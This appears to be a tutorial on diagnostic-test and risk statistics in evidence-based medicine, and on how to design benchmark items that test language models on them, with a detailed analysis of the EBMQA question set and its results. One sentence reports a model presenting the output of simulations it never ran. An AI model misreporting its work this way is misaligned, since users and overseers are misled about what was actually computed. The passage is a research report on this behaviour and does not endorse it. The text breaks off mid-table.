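# Testing language models on the numbers of evidence-based medicine: sensitivity, likelihood ratios, predictive values and relative risk

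## The numbers in question: test accuracy, predictive values and risk

Evidence-based medicine means making decisions about each patient by combining the findings of systematic research with the clinician's experience and the patient's preferences. Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996), in the BMJ editorial *Evidence based medicine*, described it as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence". That evidence includes research on how accurate diagnostic tests are and on whether treatments work and are safe. Much of it is numerical. A study of a blood test reports how many people with the disease had a positive result, and a drug trial reports how many patients had a heart attack with the drug and how many without it. Clinicians need to know how much those numbers should change their judgment, and many do not. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting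 for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, cite repeated studies in which most physicians could not work out how likely a patient is to have a disease after a positive test. Without that skill, they argue, evidence-based medicine remains "illusory".

Researchers also ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems questions about these numbers to test whether the systems reason correctly about medical evidence. Most of the systems are large language models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI models trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as generating, translating or summarising it. A prompt is the input, such as a typed question, from which the model produces an output. A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. An item is one question in a benchmark, together with its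 reference answer (the answer that counts as correct) and the scoring rule.

An item might read, "A disease affects 10% of a population, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. What is the chance that someone from that population with a positive result has the disease?" The reference answer is 66.7%. It can be calculated from a table with four cells, which also gives nearly every other number that matters in judging a test.

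### One test, 10,000 people

Suppose that 10,000 people take the test and 1,000 of them have the disease. The prevalence, the share of a stated population that has the disease, is 10%. Of the 1,000 people with the disease, 900 test positive and 100 test negative. Of the 9,000 without it, 450 test positive and 8,550 test negative.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive result | 900 (true positives) | 450 (false positives) | 1,350 |
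| Negative result | 100 (false negatives) | 8,550 (true negatives) | 8,650 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test marks positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it marks negative. Both come from reading down a column:

- Sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 900 / 1,000 = 90%
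- Specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives) = 8,550 / 9,000 = 95%

These figures describe the test. A patient holding a result wants to know something different, namely how likely the result is to be right, and the answer to that comes from reading along a row. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that belong to people who have the disease, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that belong to people who do not:

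- PPV = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 900 / 1,350 = 66.7%
- NPV = true negatives / (true negatives + false negatives) = 8,550 / 8,650 = 98.8%

Sensitivity and PPV have the same numerator, the 900 true positives, and differ only in the denominator, which is a large part of why people mix them up. The test wrongly marks only 5% of healthy people positive, but there are nine healthy people for every sick one, so there are 450 false positives, half the number of true positives. If the disease were rarer, the PPV would be lower, even with the same sensitivity and false positive rate.

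Nobody needs to draw the table to get the answer. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formulas that work directly from the three percentages:

- PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))
- NPV = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) / (specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence)

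With the figures above, the PPV is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), again 66.7%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a test result if the patient is ill into the probability that the patient is ill, given that result.

People find this calculation much easier with whole-number counts than with percentages. Feufel and colleagues gave 577 final-year medical students two problems, one in each format, before any training. The percentage problem was solved by 36% of the students and the count problem by 68%. The problems also differed in content (one was about poisonous mushrooms, the other about members of a choir), so format may not explain the whole difference, but the direction agrees with a good deal of earlier work. In a meta-analysis cited in *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* (Neth, Gradwohl and colleagues, 2021), 4% of answers were correct with percentages and 24%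 with counts.

Real tests often perform worse than the invented one. Monaghan and colleagues work through data on 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. The test for significant cancer was PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the gland, with 0.08 or above counted as positive. It gave 489 true positives, 10 false negatives, 1,400 false positives and 263 true negatives. Sensitivity was 98%, specificity 16%, PPV 26% and NPV 96%. A man who heard only that the test detects 98% of significant cancers would badly overrate a positive result, which raised his chance of having one from about 23% to 26%. A negative result was more useful because it lowered the chance to about 4%.

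A test's sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off. In the same data, raising the cut-off to 0.15 lowers sensitivity to 72% and raises specificity to 57%, while lowering it to 0.05 gives a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 3%. A question about "the sensitivity of PSA density" therefore has several right answers unless it includes a cut-off.

### From a result to a probability

Predictive values have an awkward property: they hold only for a population with the same prevalence as the one in the study. A clinician whose patients differ from the study's needs a figure that travels better. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, recommend the likelihood ratio, which says how many times more common a given result is in people with the disease than in people without it. For a test with two possible results there are two of them:

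- LR+ (positive result) = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18
- LR− (negative result) = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105

A positive result is 18 times as common among the sick as among the healthy, and a negative result is about a tenth as common. A ratio of 1 would mean the result carries no information. As a rule of thumb, ratios above 10 or below 0.1 give strong evidence for or against the disease in most circumstances, so the positive result in the example meets the threshold and the negative one narrowly misses it. Held, Balabdaoui and colleagues (2026) add in *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* that a useful test has an LR+ above 1 and an LR− below 1, and that either condition guarantees the other.

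To use a likelihood ratio one has to switch from probabilities to odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 10% chance of disease is 0.1 / 0.9, or odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then shrinks to a single multiplication:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

The pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has the disease before the test result, and the post-test probability is the chance after it. For a positive result, the post-test odds are 1/9 × 18 = 2, or 2 to 1. This is a probability of 66.7%, the PPV from the table. For a negative result, the odds are 1/9 × 0.105, or about 0.0117, which is a probability of 1.2%. This is the proportion of missed cases among negative results (100 of 8,650), and it equals 100% minus the NPV of 98.8%.

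The four cells show why the shortcut works. Among people with a positive result, the odds of disease are 900 to 450, where 900 is 0.90 × 1,000 and 450 is 0.05 × 9,000. Their ratio is (0.90 / 0.05) × (1,000 / 9,000), which is the likelihood ratio times the pre-test odds.

Prevalence and pre-test probability are equal in this example only because the calculation treats the patient as a random member of the population, which someone who comes to a clinic with symptoms is not. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) describes the procedure that guidelines prescribe: the clinician sets a pre-test probability from expert knowledge, prevalence or a risk model, updates it using the test's error rates, and bases the decision on the post-test probability. If a doctor thinks, before testing, that a patient has a 50% chance of having the disease, the odds are 1 to 1. A positive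 result raises them to 18 to 1, which is a post-test probability of about 95%.

A test with more than two possible results has a likelihood ratio for each. Deeks and Altman illustrate this with smoking history as a "test" for obstructive airway disease, in 148 patients with the disease and 144 without. They measured smoking in pack years (packs a day times years smoked). Of these patients, 42 with the disease and 2 without had smoked 40 pack years or more, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20.4. Between 20 and 40 pack years the ratio was 1.01, so a history in this range barely changes the probability of disease. For a patient with a pre-test probability of 10%, a history of 40 pack years or more raises the probability to 69%.

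That figure is less certain than it looks. Only two people without the disease had smoked so much, and the 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio of 20.4 (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 5.04 to 82.8. The same calculation with those two limits gives post-test probabilities of 36% and 90%. The article also contains two small discrepancies that could affect a question taken from it. The text gives the ratio as 20.3, calculated from rounded percentages, while the table gives 20.4, calculated from the raw counts. The last step of the worked example divides by 3.37 instead of 3.27, although the printed answer, 0.69, is correct.

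The table itself is also open to doubt, because somebody had to decide who has the disease. Monaghan and colleagues assume, "for simplicity", that the biopsy was right about every man. Obradović and Ziegler consider what happens when the reference test makes mistakes. Researchers can then narrow the true sensitivity and specificity only to a set of possible pairs, and the medical literature directs clinicians to apply Bayes' rule to every pair, which gives a range of post-test probabilities. For some tests, this range surrounds the pre-test probability whether the result is positive or negative, so a clinician who follows the procedure ends up less certain than before. Obradović and Ziegler prove that this happens when the set contains one pair that adds up to 100%, which means an LR+ of 1 and an uninformative test, and another pair that does not. They then revisit an influential 2020 study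 that recommended chest CT scans for detecting COVID-19 because of their 96.5% sensitivity, measured against an imperfect laboratory test. The data do not rule out that the scan was a test that leaves clinicians less certain.

This matters a great deal when a model has to supply the sensitivity and specificity itself, but not when the item gives them, because the calculation then has only one answer.

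### Risk and treatment

A drug trial produces a table of the same shape, with treatment in place of the test result and the outcome in place of the disease. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for systematic reviews, mentions a treatment that reduces events from 4% to 3%. With 1,000 people in each group, the table looks like this.

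| | Event | No event | Total | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment | 30 | 970 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Comparison | 40 | 960 | 1,000 | 4% |

Relative risk, also called the risk ratio, is the risk of an outcome in one group divided by the risk in the comparison group. Here it is 3% / 4% = 0.75. A value of 1 means the risk is the same in both groups. Reports often give the relative risk reduction instead, which here is 1 − 0.75, or 25%.

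Absolute risk reduction is the difference between the two risks, here 4% − 3% = 1 percentage point. The number needed to treat (NNT) is one divided by that difference, here 1 / 0.01 = 100. On average, 100 people have to take the treatment for one of them to avoid the event.

The odds ratio is the odds of an event in the treatment group divided by the odds in the comparison group. Here the odds are 30 to 970 and 40 to 960, so the odds ratio is 0.74. This is close to the relative risk of 0.75 because the event is rare, but the two measures differ more when events are common. Higgins and colleagues compare the 4%-to-3% case with a treatment that cuts events from 80% to 60%. Its relative risk is also 0.75, but its odds ratio is 0.375, its absolute reduction is 20 percentage points and its number needed to treat is 5. Readers therefore need the risk in the comparison group as well as the relative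 risk to judge the size of the benefit.

Researchers often have to use an odds ratio, even though people easily mistake it for a relative risk. In a case-control study, investigators start with people who already have the disease, choose a number of people without it, and compare their past exposures. Because the investigators decide what share of the sample is sick, they can't calculate the risk of disease from it, but they can calculate an odds ratio. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in a companion article on risk in the *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* series, illustrate this with a Spanish study of radon and lung cancer in people who had never smoked: 192 of 489 patients and 195 of 751 controls had high exposure at home, an odds ratio of 1.84.

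The same tutorial also includes a real trial, in which 659 of 3,305 men taking the drug dutasteride developed prostate cancer over four years, compared with 858 of 3,424 men in the control group. The risks were 20% and 25%, the relative risk was 0.80 and the absolute reduction was 5.1 percentage points. One divided by 0.051 is 19.6, which gives a number needed to treat (NNT) of 20 because the convention, according to the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM), is always to round up. The NNT is incomplete without the time period, since 20 men have to take the drug for four years to prevent one case.

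### Why test designers like these numbers

The PPV of a test can be calculated from its sensitivity, its specificity and the prevalence of the condition, so a designer can check a language model's reply against one correct answer, given a rule for rounding. Many other questions a doctor might ask, such as whether to operate on a frail patient, have no answer that all experts accept. The designer can also change the prevalence from 10% to 7%, recalculate the reference answer, and have a new item that a model is unlikely to have memorised. This helps against what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls data contamination, where a model has trained on a benchmark's own questions and scores too well on them.

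Wrong answers are also informative, because people have been getting these problems wrong in known ways for decades. The best-known case is the mammography problem, in which 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer test positive. The chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer is 7.8%, but Neth and colleagues report that most people without training say 70% or 80%. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, which means judging a test result without considering how common the disease is. In the 10,000-person example, a model that answers "90%" has very probably repeated the sensitivity.

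A correct calculation does not settle whether the figures apply to a particular patient. Sackett and colleagues left that judgment to the clinician's expertise and warned that even excellent evidence may not fit an individual.

An error in this calculation matters because treatment decisions depend on the result. Obradović and Ziegler consider the simplest case, a treatment that helps people who have the disease and harms people who do not. If B is the benefit to a sick patient, H the harm to a healthy one and p the probability of disease, treating is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means when p is above H / (B + H). If the harm is three times the benefit, the threshold is 75%. For a patient from the 10,000 who tests positive, the correct probability of 66.7% is below the threshold, so the doctor should hold off, perhaps for a second test. A doctor who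 accepted "90%" from a model would give a treatment that on average does such patients more harm than good.

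## Choosing what an item should test

A model that gives the wrong chance of disease after a positive test may have ignored the prevalence, remembered a wrong one, slipped in the multiplication, or used a sensitivity from a study of quite different patients. The wrong number alone does not show which. A designer can separate these failures by controlling what each item supplies, and four kinds of item cover most of the ground:

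- A recall item asks for a published figure and supplies no data.
- A calculation item supplies every number needed and asks for a derived one.
- A vignette item describes a patient and asks for a probability that the model must estimate.
- An applicability item asks whether a figure fits the patient or population described, or whether information is missing.

### One likelihood ratio, four questions

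The smoking data that Deeks and Altman published can supply an item of each kind.

| Kind | Question | Reference answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | In the smoking data that Deeks and Altman published in 2004, what was the likelihood ratio for obstructive airway disease of a history of 40 pack years or more? | 20.4 |
| Calculation | Of 148 patients with obstructive airway disease, 42 had smoked 40 pack years or more. Of 144 patients without it, 2 had. What is the likelihood ratio of such a history? | 20.4 |
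| Vignette | A 61-year-old man sees his family doctor because he gets breathless on the stairs. He has smoked a pack a day for 45 years. What is the probability that he has obstructive airway disease? | 69% if the pre-test probability is 10%, 90% if it is 30% |
| Applicability | A study found a likelihood ratio of 20.4 for a history of 40 pack years or more. A patient has smoked 25 pack years. Should her doctor use 20.4? | No. The figure belongs to heavier smokers |

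The recall and calculation items have the same answer, 20.4, but test different abilities. A model can get the answer by division without having seen the article in training, or recall it from the article without understanding what a likelihood ratio is.

The vignette item does not mention a likelihood ratio or give a pre-test probability, but the model needs both to answer it. The designer therefore has to get the reference answer from another source, such as the records of similar patients. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) does this with a fixed template (a patient with certain features and a question about one outcome) and answers computed from patient data.

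The applicability item requires no arithmetic. The model only has to notice that 25 is less than 40. The likelihood ratio for the patient's own range was close to 1, so a doctor who used 20.4 would greatly overestimate her post-test probability. Another version gives the likelihood ratio but not the pre-test probability and asks for the post-test probability, so the correct reply is that a number is missing.

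Misfits in practice are often harder to see. *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (2025) gives the example of suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The doctor may start from Wells' score, which reflects the patient's own symptoms and risk factors, and then order an ultrasound. The ultrasound's published sensitivity and specificity don't account for those features, so Bayes' rule combines a number about this patient with two numbers about an average one. A vignette item whose answer is calculated this way has the same problem.

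Deleting part of a question does not reliably make it unanswerable. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations to test whether models would notice the gap. An audit of 33 shortened prompts found that 14 were still answerable, and 7 were administrative or rewriting tasks that did not call for expressing doubt. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a better method, written for maths problems, which removes a critical piece of information so that no unique answer remains, without introducing a contradiction.

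### Matching the item to the metric

A recall item is fair only if one published figure answers it. Predictive values don't meet this condition because they change with prevalence. In the 10,000-person example, the PPV would drop from 66.7% to 15.4% if the prevalence were 1% instead of 10%. The question "What is the PPV of this test?" therefore has no single answer unless it specifies a population, and then it mostly tests memory for the mix of patients in one study.

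Likelihood ratios do not depend on the pre-test probability, as Held and colleagues note, but they depend on who was in the study. Cough would have a much higher positive likelihood ratio (LR+) for pneumonia if the comparison group were healthy volunteers than if it were people with bronchitis. Yet EBMQA, the question set that Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2024) built for *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical vs. Semantic Medical Knowledge*, includes an item on the LR+ of breathlessness at rest in asthma that gives no comparison group.

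| Metric | Suitable kinds | What a recall item must name | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity, specificity | Recall, calculation, applicability | Test, threshold, patient group, comparison group | Both change with the cut-off and with the people studied |
| LR+, LR− | All four | The same | They leave prevalence out, but they inherit every other dependence of sensitivity and specificity |
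| PPV, NPV | Calculation | Not suitable | They have no fixed value without a population |
| Prevalence, incidence (new cases over a period) | Recall, applicability | Place, date and age group, plus the period for incidence | The same disease can be common in one country or decade and rare in another |
| Pre-test and post-test probability | Vignette, or calculation if the item supplies the inputs | Not suitable | They belong to a patient |
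| Relative risk | Recall, calculation, applicability | Exposure or treatment, comparator, outcome, follow-up | The ratio against placebo differs from the ratio against another drug |
| Absolute risk reduction, NNT | Calculation, applicability | As for relative risk, plus the risk in the comparison group | The same relative risk gives very different benefits at 4% and at 80% |

### What happens when a question leaves numbers out

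*Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li and Rui, 2024) best demonstrates that these distinctions matter, though it comes from outside medicine. Li and Rui gave models probability problems under three conditions. Structured problems contained everything needed, and semi-structured problems contained only the base rate, which medicine calls prevalence or pre-test probability. In unstructured problems, the model had to supply every term of Bayes' rule itself. The experiments ran in July and August 2024.

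In the structured test, 15 models answered 16 problems adapted from psychology experiments. In one problem, 15% of a city's residents are 185 cm or taller, and a witness who judges height correctly 80% of the time says that an attacker was that tall. The chance that the witness is right is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or 41%. Five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, averaged 96% correct. Four cheaper models averaged 67%, and the small or outdated ones averaged 11%. In earlier research, fewer than 35% of people had solved this problem.

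The leading models scored only 39% on one of the other problems, but that score is suspect. The problem adds a second witness, who is right 70% of the time and says the attacker was short, yet the answer key still gives 41% as the correct probability. If the witnesses err independently, Bayes' rule gives 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.119), or 23%, so a model that solved the problem correctly would have been marked wrong.

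The semi-structured test can detect neglect of the base rate without anyone knowing the right answer. In the prompt, psychologists have written descriptions of 100 professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities. The model is given one of these descriptions, of "Jason", and has to give the probability that he is a computer scientist. In a second version, 25 of the professors are in computer science and 75 are in the humanities. The likelihood ratio of the description is the same in both versions, whatever it is, but the pre-test odds are 3 in the first and 1/3 in the second. The odds calculated from the two replies should therefore differ by a factor of 9.

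With a bland description (Jason is 30, married, able and well liked), four of six models gave a factor at or very near 9. With a description of a man who enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles, the factor fell to between 1.2 and 2.6. GPT-4o answered 78% when three quarters of the professors were computer scientists and 74% when a quarter were. To be consistent with its 74%, the first answer should have been 96%. A description that suited the humanities produced factors between 1.0 and 1.6.

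The good result with the bland description is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that merely repeats the supplied 75% or 25% also scores 9. The failure with the vivid descriptions is solid, but it was easy to undo. When Li and Rui changed "indicate" to "compute" in the prompt, GPT-4o's factor for the computer science description rose from 1.25 to 9.98, so the model could do the calculation but the original wording did not prompt it to.

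For the unstructured test, Li and Rui wrote a sketch of "Adam", an animal lover with a curiosity about plants, and asked five models how likely he was to be a graduate student in agricultural and veterinary science, in business or in computer science. They asked separately for the base rates and for Adam's similarity to a typical student in each field. GPT-4o estimated that 2% to 4% of graduate students were in agricultural and veterinary science, but gave Adam a 44% to 70% chance of being in that field. Across the five models, the probabilities correlated positively with similarity (0.90 to 0.98) and negatively with the base rates (−0.88 to −0.95).

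To justify raising the probability from 2% to 44%, the sketch would need a likelihood ratio of about 38, which is large for evidence such as a love of animals. Li and Rui also asked the models for the likelihoods, and the resulting ratios were close to 1. This evidence is poor, though, because the prompt asked how probable it was that the sketch "was about Adam" if he was in the field, which is not the quantity Bayes' rule needs.

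Prompts that pushed harder for Bayes' rule helped little. GPT-4o worked through the rule step by step only when the prompt listed the terms to estimate, and it then used base rates of 10% to 30% for a field whose base rate it had put at 2% to 4% when asked directly. Its final answers were still 26% to 42%.

Newer models have closed much of the gap when they are given the numbers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models the starting probabilities, the full likelihoods and the results of up to six experiments on fictional proteins. Models that had to answer at once ended up giving the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian calculation did. Open models from 2026 that could write out their working first came close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were numerical slips. In a harder version with no simple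 formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had not run, but it matched the exact method once it had a Python environment.

Filbry and colleagues also tested models on the game of 20 Questions, in which a model has to supply its own likelihoods for each answer. Working through the problem first helped here too, and the best model stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions. However, a model can be consistent with likelihoods that are wrong, and patients need correct ones.

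A test can also make the base rate irrelevant by accident. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. The models' answers came close to Bayes' rule. But in at least 99% of trials the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the answer 100% whatever the base rate. The order of the questions also affected Claude's answers, which were always 100% if it had estimated the likelihoods first and had a median of 95% otherwise.

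The nearest medical parallel is *MoBayes* (2026), which sorted 49 diseases into common, intermediate and rare. GPT-5.4 on its own did much worse on the rare ones, while a system that kept its disease statistics in a separate table performed nearly the same across all three groups. A model should favor common diseases to some extent, so this does not prove that GPT-5.4's base rates were wrong. An item that has the model state a disease's base rate would show whether they were.

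### Are recall and arithmetic reasoning?

Many people who build medical benchmarks would say that an item should test more than recall of a formula and arithmetic. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) used a classifier to sort the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks and found that only 32.8% needed complex reasoning. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) argue that multiple-choice tests capture factual recall more than usefulness in practice. Doctors do not do the arithmetic in their heads. Obradović and Ziegler describe Fagan's nomogram, a chart from 1975 on which a clinician draws a straight line from the pre-test probability through the likelihood ratio to read off the post-test probability. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, writes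 that a physician who cannot recall a scoring formula is not incompetent.

Recall and calculation items are still needed, because a post-test probability is only as good as the numbers that go into it. When GPT-4o gave Adam a 26% to 42% chance of studying animals or crops, it followed Bayes' rule but used a base rate several times too high. Someone who saw only the final answer would have blamed the reasoning, so the separate question about base rates was needed to find the error.

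A vignette doesn't guarantee that an item tests reasoning. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 719 exam questions that ask for the most likely diagnosis and ranked the five options by how often each appeared near the patient's symptoms in a large body of text. This method got 46.7% right, compared with 44.1% for OLMo, a small language model trained on the same text. Both are weak by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models, but it shows that association alone can be enough to answer some questions with realistic patient stories.

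Recall and calculation items are therefore best used as controls. The designer can ask about the same clinical problem with all the numbers, with some and with none, and compare the scores. A model that does well on the calculation but badly on the vignette is either getting the inputs wrong or failing to recognise which calculation to do. A recall score alone shows memory, and a strong model that can work step by step should now score close to perfect on calculation alone.

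### What to write down before drafting

Most of the faults described above came from a decision that nobody had made explicitly. A designer should settle these on paper first:

- The claim that the score will support. McKinney and colleagues point out that the research question determines the reference standard. "The model can calculate a PPV" needs only a formula, while "the model can estimate a patient's risk" needs evidence about patients.
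- The numbers that each item supplies and withholds, and which items are versions of the same problem.
- The test, threshold, patient group, comparison group, place and date behind every published figure, and the comparator and follow-up behind every risk.
- The source of each reference answer, the working and the range of replies that count as correct. A second person should redo the working, which would probably have caught the two-witness problem.
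- The help that the model gets, such as a formula, a search engine or a calculator. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recalls that when calculators came into American school tests, the national assessment began to class maths items as calculator-inactive, calculator-neutral or calculator-active. The same check works here: what could the tool do with this item on its own?
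- The exact wording, down to the verb, and whether the prompt warns that some questions have no answer. In figures that *Jev in Medicine* (2026) cites, GPT-4o recognised 3.7% of unanswerable medical questions without a warning and 44% to 52% with one. GPT-6 Sol, also without a warning, recognised 8.6%.
- The version of the model, its settings and the number of repeats. Li and Rui put each structured question to each model at least 100 times, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

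## Recall items: how EBMQA was built and what it found

EBMQA is the fullest attempt so far to test whether language models can recall the published numbers of evidence-based medicine. It has 105,222 short multiple-choice questions, nearly all of them recall items. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tested two leading models of early 2024, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 24,542 of the questions. On the numerical questions they answered rather than skipped, GPT-4 was right 57% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 61%. Six doctors and medical students scored 82% on a small sample. How much we can learn about a model from these scores depends on where the questions and answers came from.

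### From a study to a question

The team generated the questions automatically from a database owned by Kahun, an Israeli company that makes a diagnostic tool for clinicians. The database is a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are medical concepts and whose edges are the relations between them. According to *Assessing the Performance of a New Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Support Tool* (Ben-Shabat, Sloma and colleagues, 2021), it holds 20 million facts and figures from more than 50,000 sources, including core clinical journals and textbooks of internal medicine. Each figure has a reference to its source, which lets the tool give more weight to stronger evidence.

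A figure in the graph becomes a question in five steps:

1. One node holds a source, usually a disorder, and a background, usually a population. Another node holds a target, usually a symptom or sign. The edge between them holds the type of relation and its value, such as a prevalence of 60%.
2. Each type of relation has one template. The template for prevalence is "What is the prevalence of target in background with source?", and the data from the two nodes fill the three slots.
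3. The graph has a low and a high estimate for each figure. The midpoint between them becomes the reference value.
4. The team cut the scale for each type of question into ranges. The range that contains the midpoint is the correct answer.
5. "I do not know" joins the options, and the prompt tells the model to choose one without adding any text.

When a question appeared more than once, the team kept one copy and averaged the reference values. They also removed questions with more than one disorder or population.

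Step 4 cuts the values into ranges using one of two schemes. For figures between 0 and 1, such as sensitivities, the team took the median of all the reference values of that type and their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their median. The middle range runs from one MAD below the median to one MAD above it, with the low and high ranges on either side. In one published question the cuts are at 5% and 54%, so the median must have been about 29.5% and the MAD about 24.5 percentage points.

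By definition, about half of all values lie within one MAD of the median, so the middle range should be correct about half the time. It is correct in 46,431 of the 89,321 questions with three ranges (52%), compared with 32% for the low range and 16% for the high range. A program that always picked the middle range would therefore get 52% of these questions right.

Ratios need a different scheme, because values above 1 and values below 1 point in opposite directions. The team split the values at 1 and then split each group at its own median, which gives four ranges. One of the likelihood-ratio items in the preprint by Avnat and colleagues is "What is the positive likelihood ratio of dyspnea at rest in patients with Asthma?" (Dyspnea is breathlessness.) The options are "I do not know" and the four ranges in the first column below. The last column shows the result of the odds calculation for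 a patient who starts with a 10% chance of asthma.

| Range offered | Meaning | Chance of asthma if the patient is breathless at rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greater than 3.7 | The symptom is much more common with asthma | Above 29% |
| Between 1.01 and 3.7 | Somewhat more common | 10% to 29% |
| Between 0.35 and 0.99 | Somewhat less common | 4% to 10% |
| Less than 0.35 | Much less common | Below 4% |

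The cutoff of 3.7 was chosen because it is the median of the positive likelihood ratios (LR+) above 1 in this set, and it has no clinical significance. A ratio of exactly 1 falls in none of the ranges, so the correct answer can never be that a symptom gives no information about asthma.

A small part of EBMQA consists of 2,542 non-numerical "semantic" questions. Each asks which of up to six options is most common, for example which subtype of dementia. The option with the highest figure in the graph is correct, as are any others with figures within 10% of it.

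### Mostly a test of sensitivity

The 105,222 items fall into 13 types. Sensitivity accounts for 74,140 of them, or 70%. Eight types have fewer than 900 items each and together make up less than 7% of the set: specificity, LR+, LR−, positive predictive value, negative predictive value, relative risk, prevalence and associated risk. The remaining types are risk factor, association, incidence and the semantic questions, which are counted here as one type.

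Most of the sensitivity items concern symptoms and diseases rather than laboratory tests. MedCity News' *In This Round, Humans 1, AI LLMs 0* (2024) reprinted a typical question: "Among patients with diverticulitis, what is the prevalence of patients with fistula?" Diverticulitis is an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall, and a fistula is an abnormal channel that can form as a complication. Although the question uses the word "prevalence", the answer is the sensitivity of fistula as a sign of diverticulitis.

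That knowledge is useful, but a doctor can't tell from sensitivity alone how much a symptom should change the probability of a diagnosis. A symptom that 50% of patients have is strong evidence if 5% of people without the disease have it (LR+ 10), but worthless if 50% of them do (LR+ 1). EBMQA has more than 80 sensitivity items for every specificity item. A model could answer all the sensitivity items correctly without knowing the specificities it needs to calculate likelihood ratios.

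### The run on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus

The team gave both models all 2,542 semantic questions and 22,000 numerical ones. They selected the numerical questions by quota rather than by simple random sampling: 1,000 for each of four question types, 500 for each of seven medical disciplines, 1,500 for each of three levels of disease prevalence, and so on. The overall accuracy is an average over this mix, so it would probably change somewhat with a different one.

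| | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic questions answered | 2,320 of 2,542 (94.6%) | 2,499 of 2,542 (98.3%) |
| Correct, of those answered | 68.7% | 68.4% |
| Numerical questions answered | 14,005 of 22,000 (63.7%) | 21,215 of 22,000 (96.4%) |
| Correct, of those answered | 8,583 (61.3%) | 12,038 (56.7%) |

Two published versions of these results contain errors. The main results table in the journal article swaps two of the four percentages for numerical questions, giving GPT-4 an accuracy of 63.66% and Claude 3 Opus an answer rate of 56.74%, so GPT-4 wrongly appears to be the more accurate model. The preprint's abstract gives Claude 3 Opus an accuracy of 63.7%, which is its answer rate, and MedCity News repeated that figure. The counts in the text of both versions agree with each other and with the table above.

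Accuracy here excludes the questions a model declined, and Claude 3 Opus declined more than a third of the numerical questions, which explains part of its lead over GPT-4. On the 13,867 questions that both models answered, Claude 3 Opus got 61.2% right and GPT-4 got 59.5%, a gap of 1.7 percentage points instead of 4.6. If every "I do not know" counted as wrong, GPT-4 would be well ahead.

The position of the correct range mattered more than the subject. When the middle range was correct, Claude 3 Opus was right 81% of the time and GPT-4 48%. GPT-4 was more accurate when the correct range was the low one (64% against 47%) or the high one (64% against 37%). Claude 3 Opus evidently leaned towards the middle option, and the method of cutting the ranges favours that tendency.

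Differences between medical fields were smaller. Claude 3 Opus did best on cancers (69%) and worst on genitourinary disorders (58%), while GPT-4 did best on cardiovascular disorders (60%) and worst on cancers (53%). GPT-4 was less accurate on rare disorders (53%) than on common ones (59%), but Claude 3 Opus was more accurate on rare disorders (64%) than on common ones (60%). Claude 3 Opus answered far fewer of the questions about rare disorders, and may have done better on them because it skipped the hard ones.

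The published comparison by question type covers only four of the 12 numerical types, but subtracting those four from the totals gives a combined figure for the other eight.

| Question type | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 64.0% (5,510 of 8,611) | 58.1% (8,394 of 14,446) |
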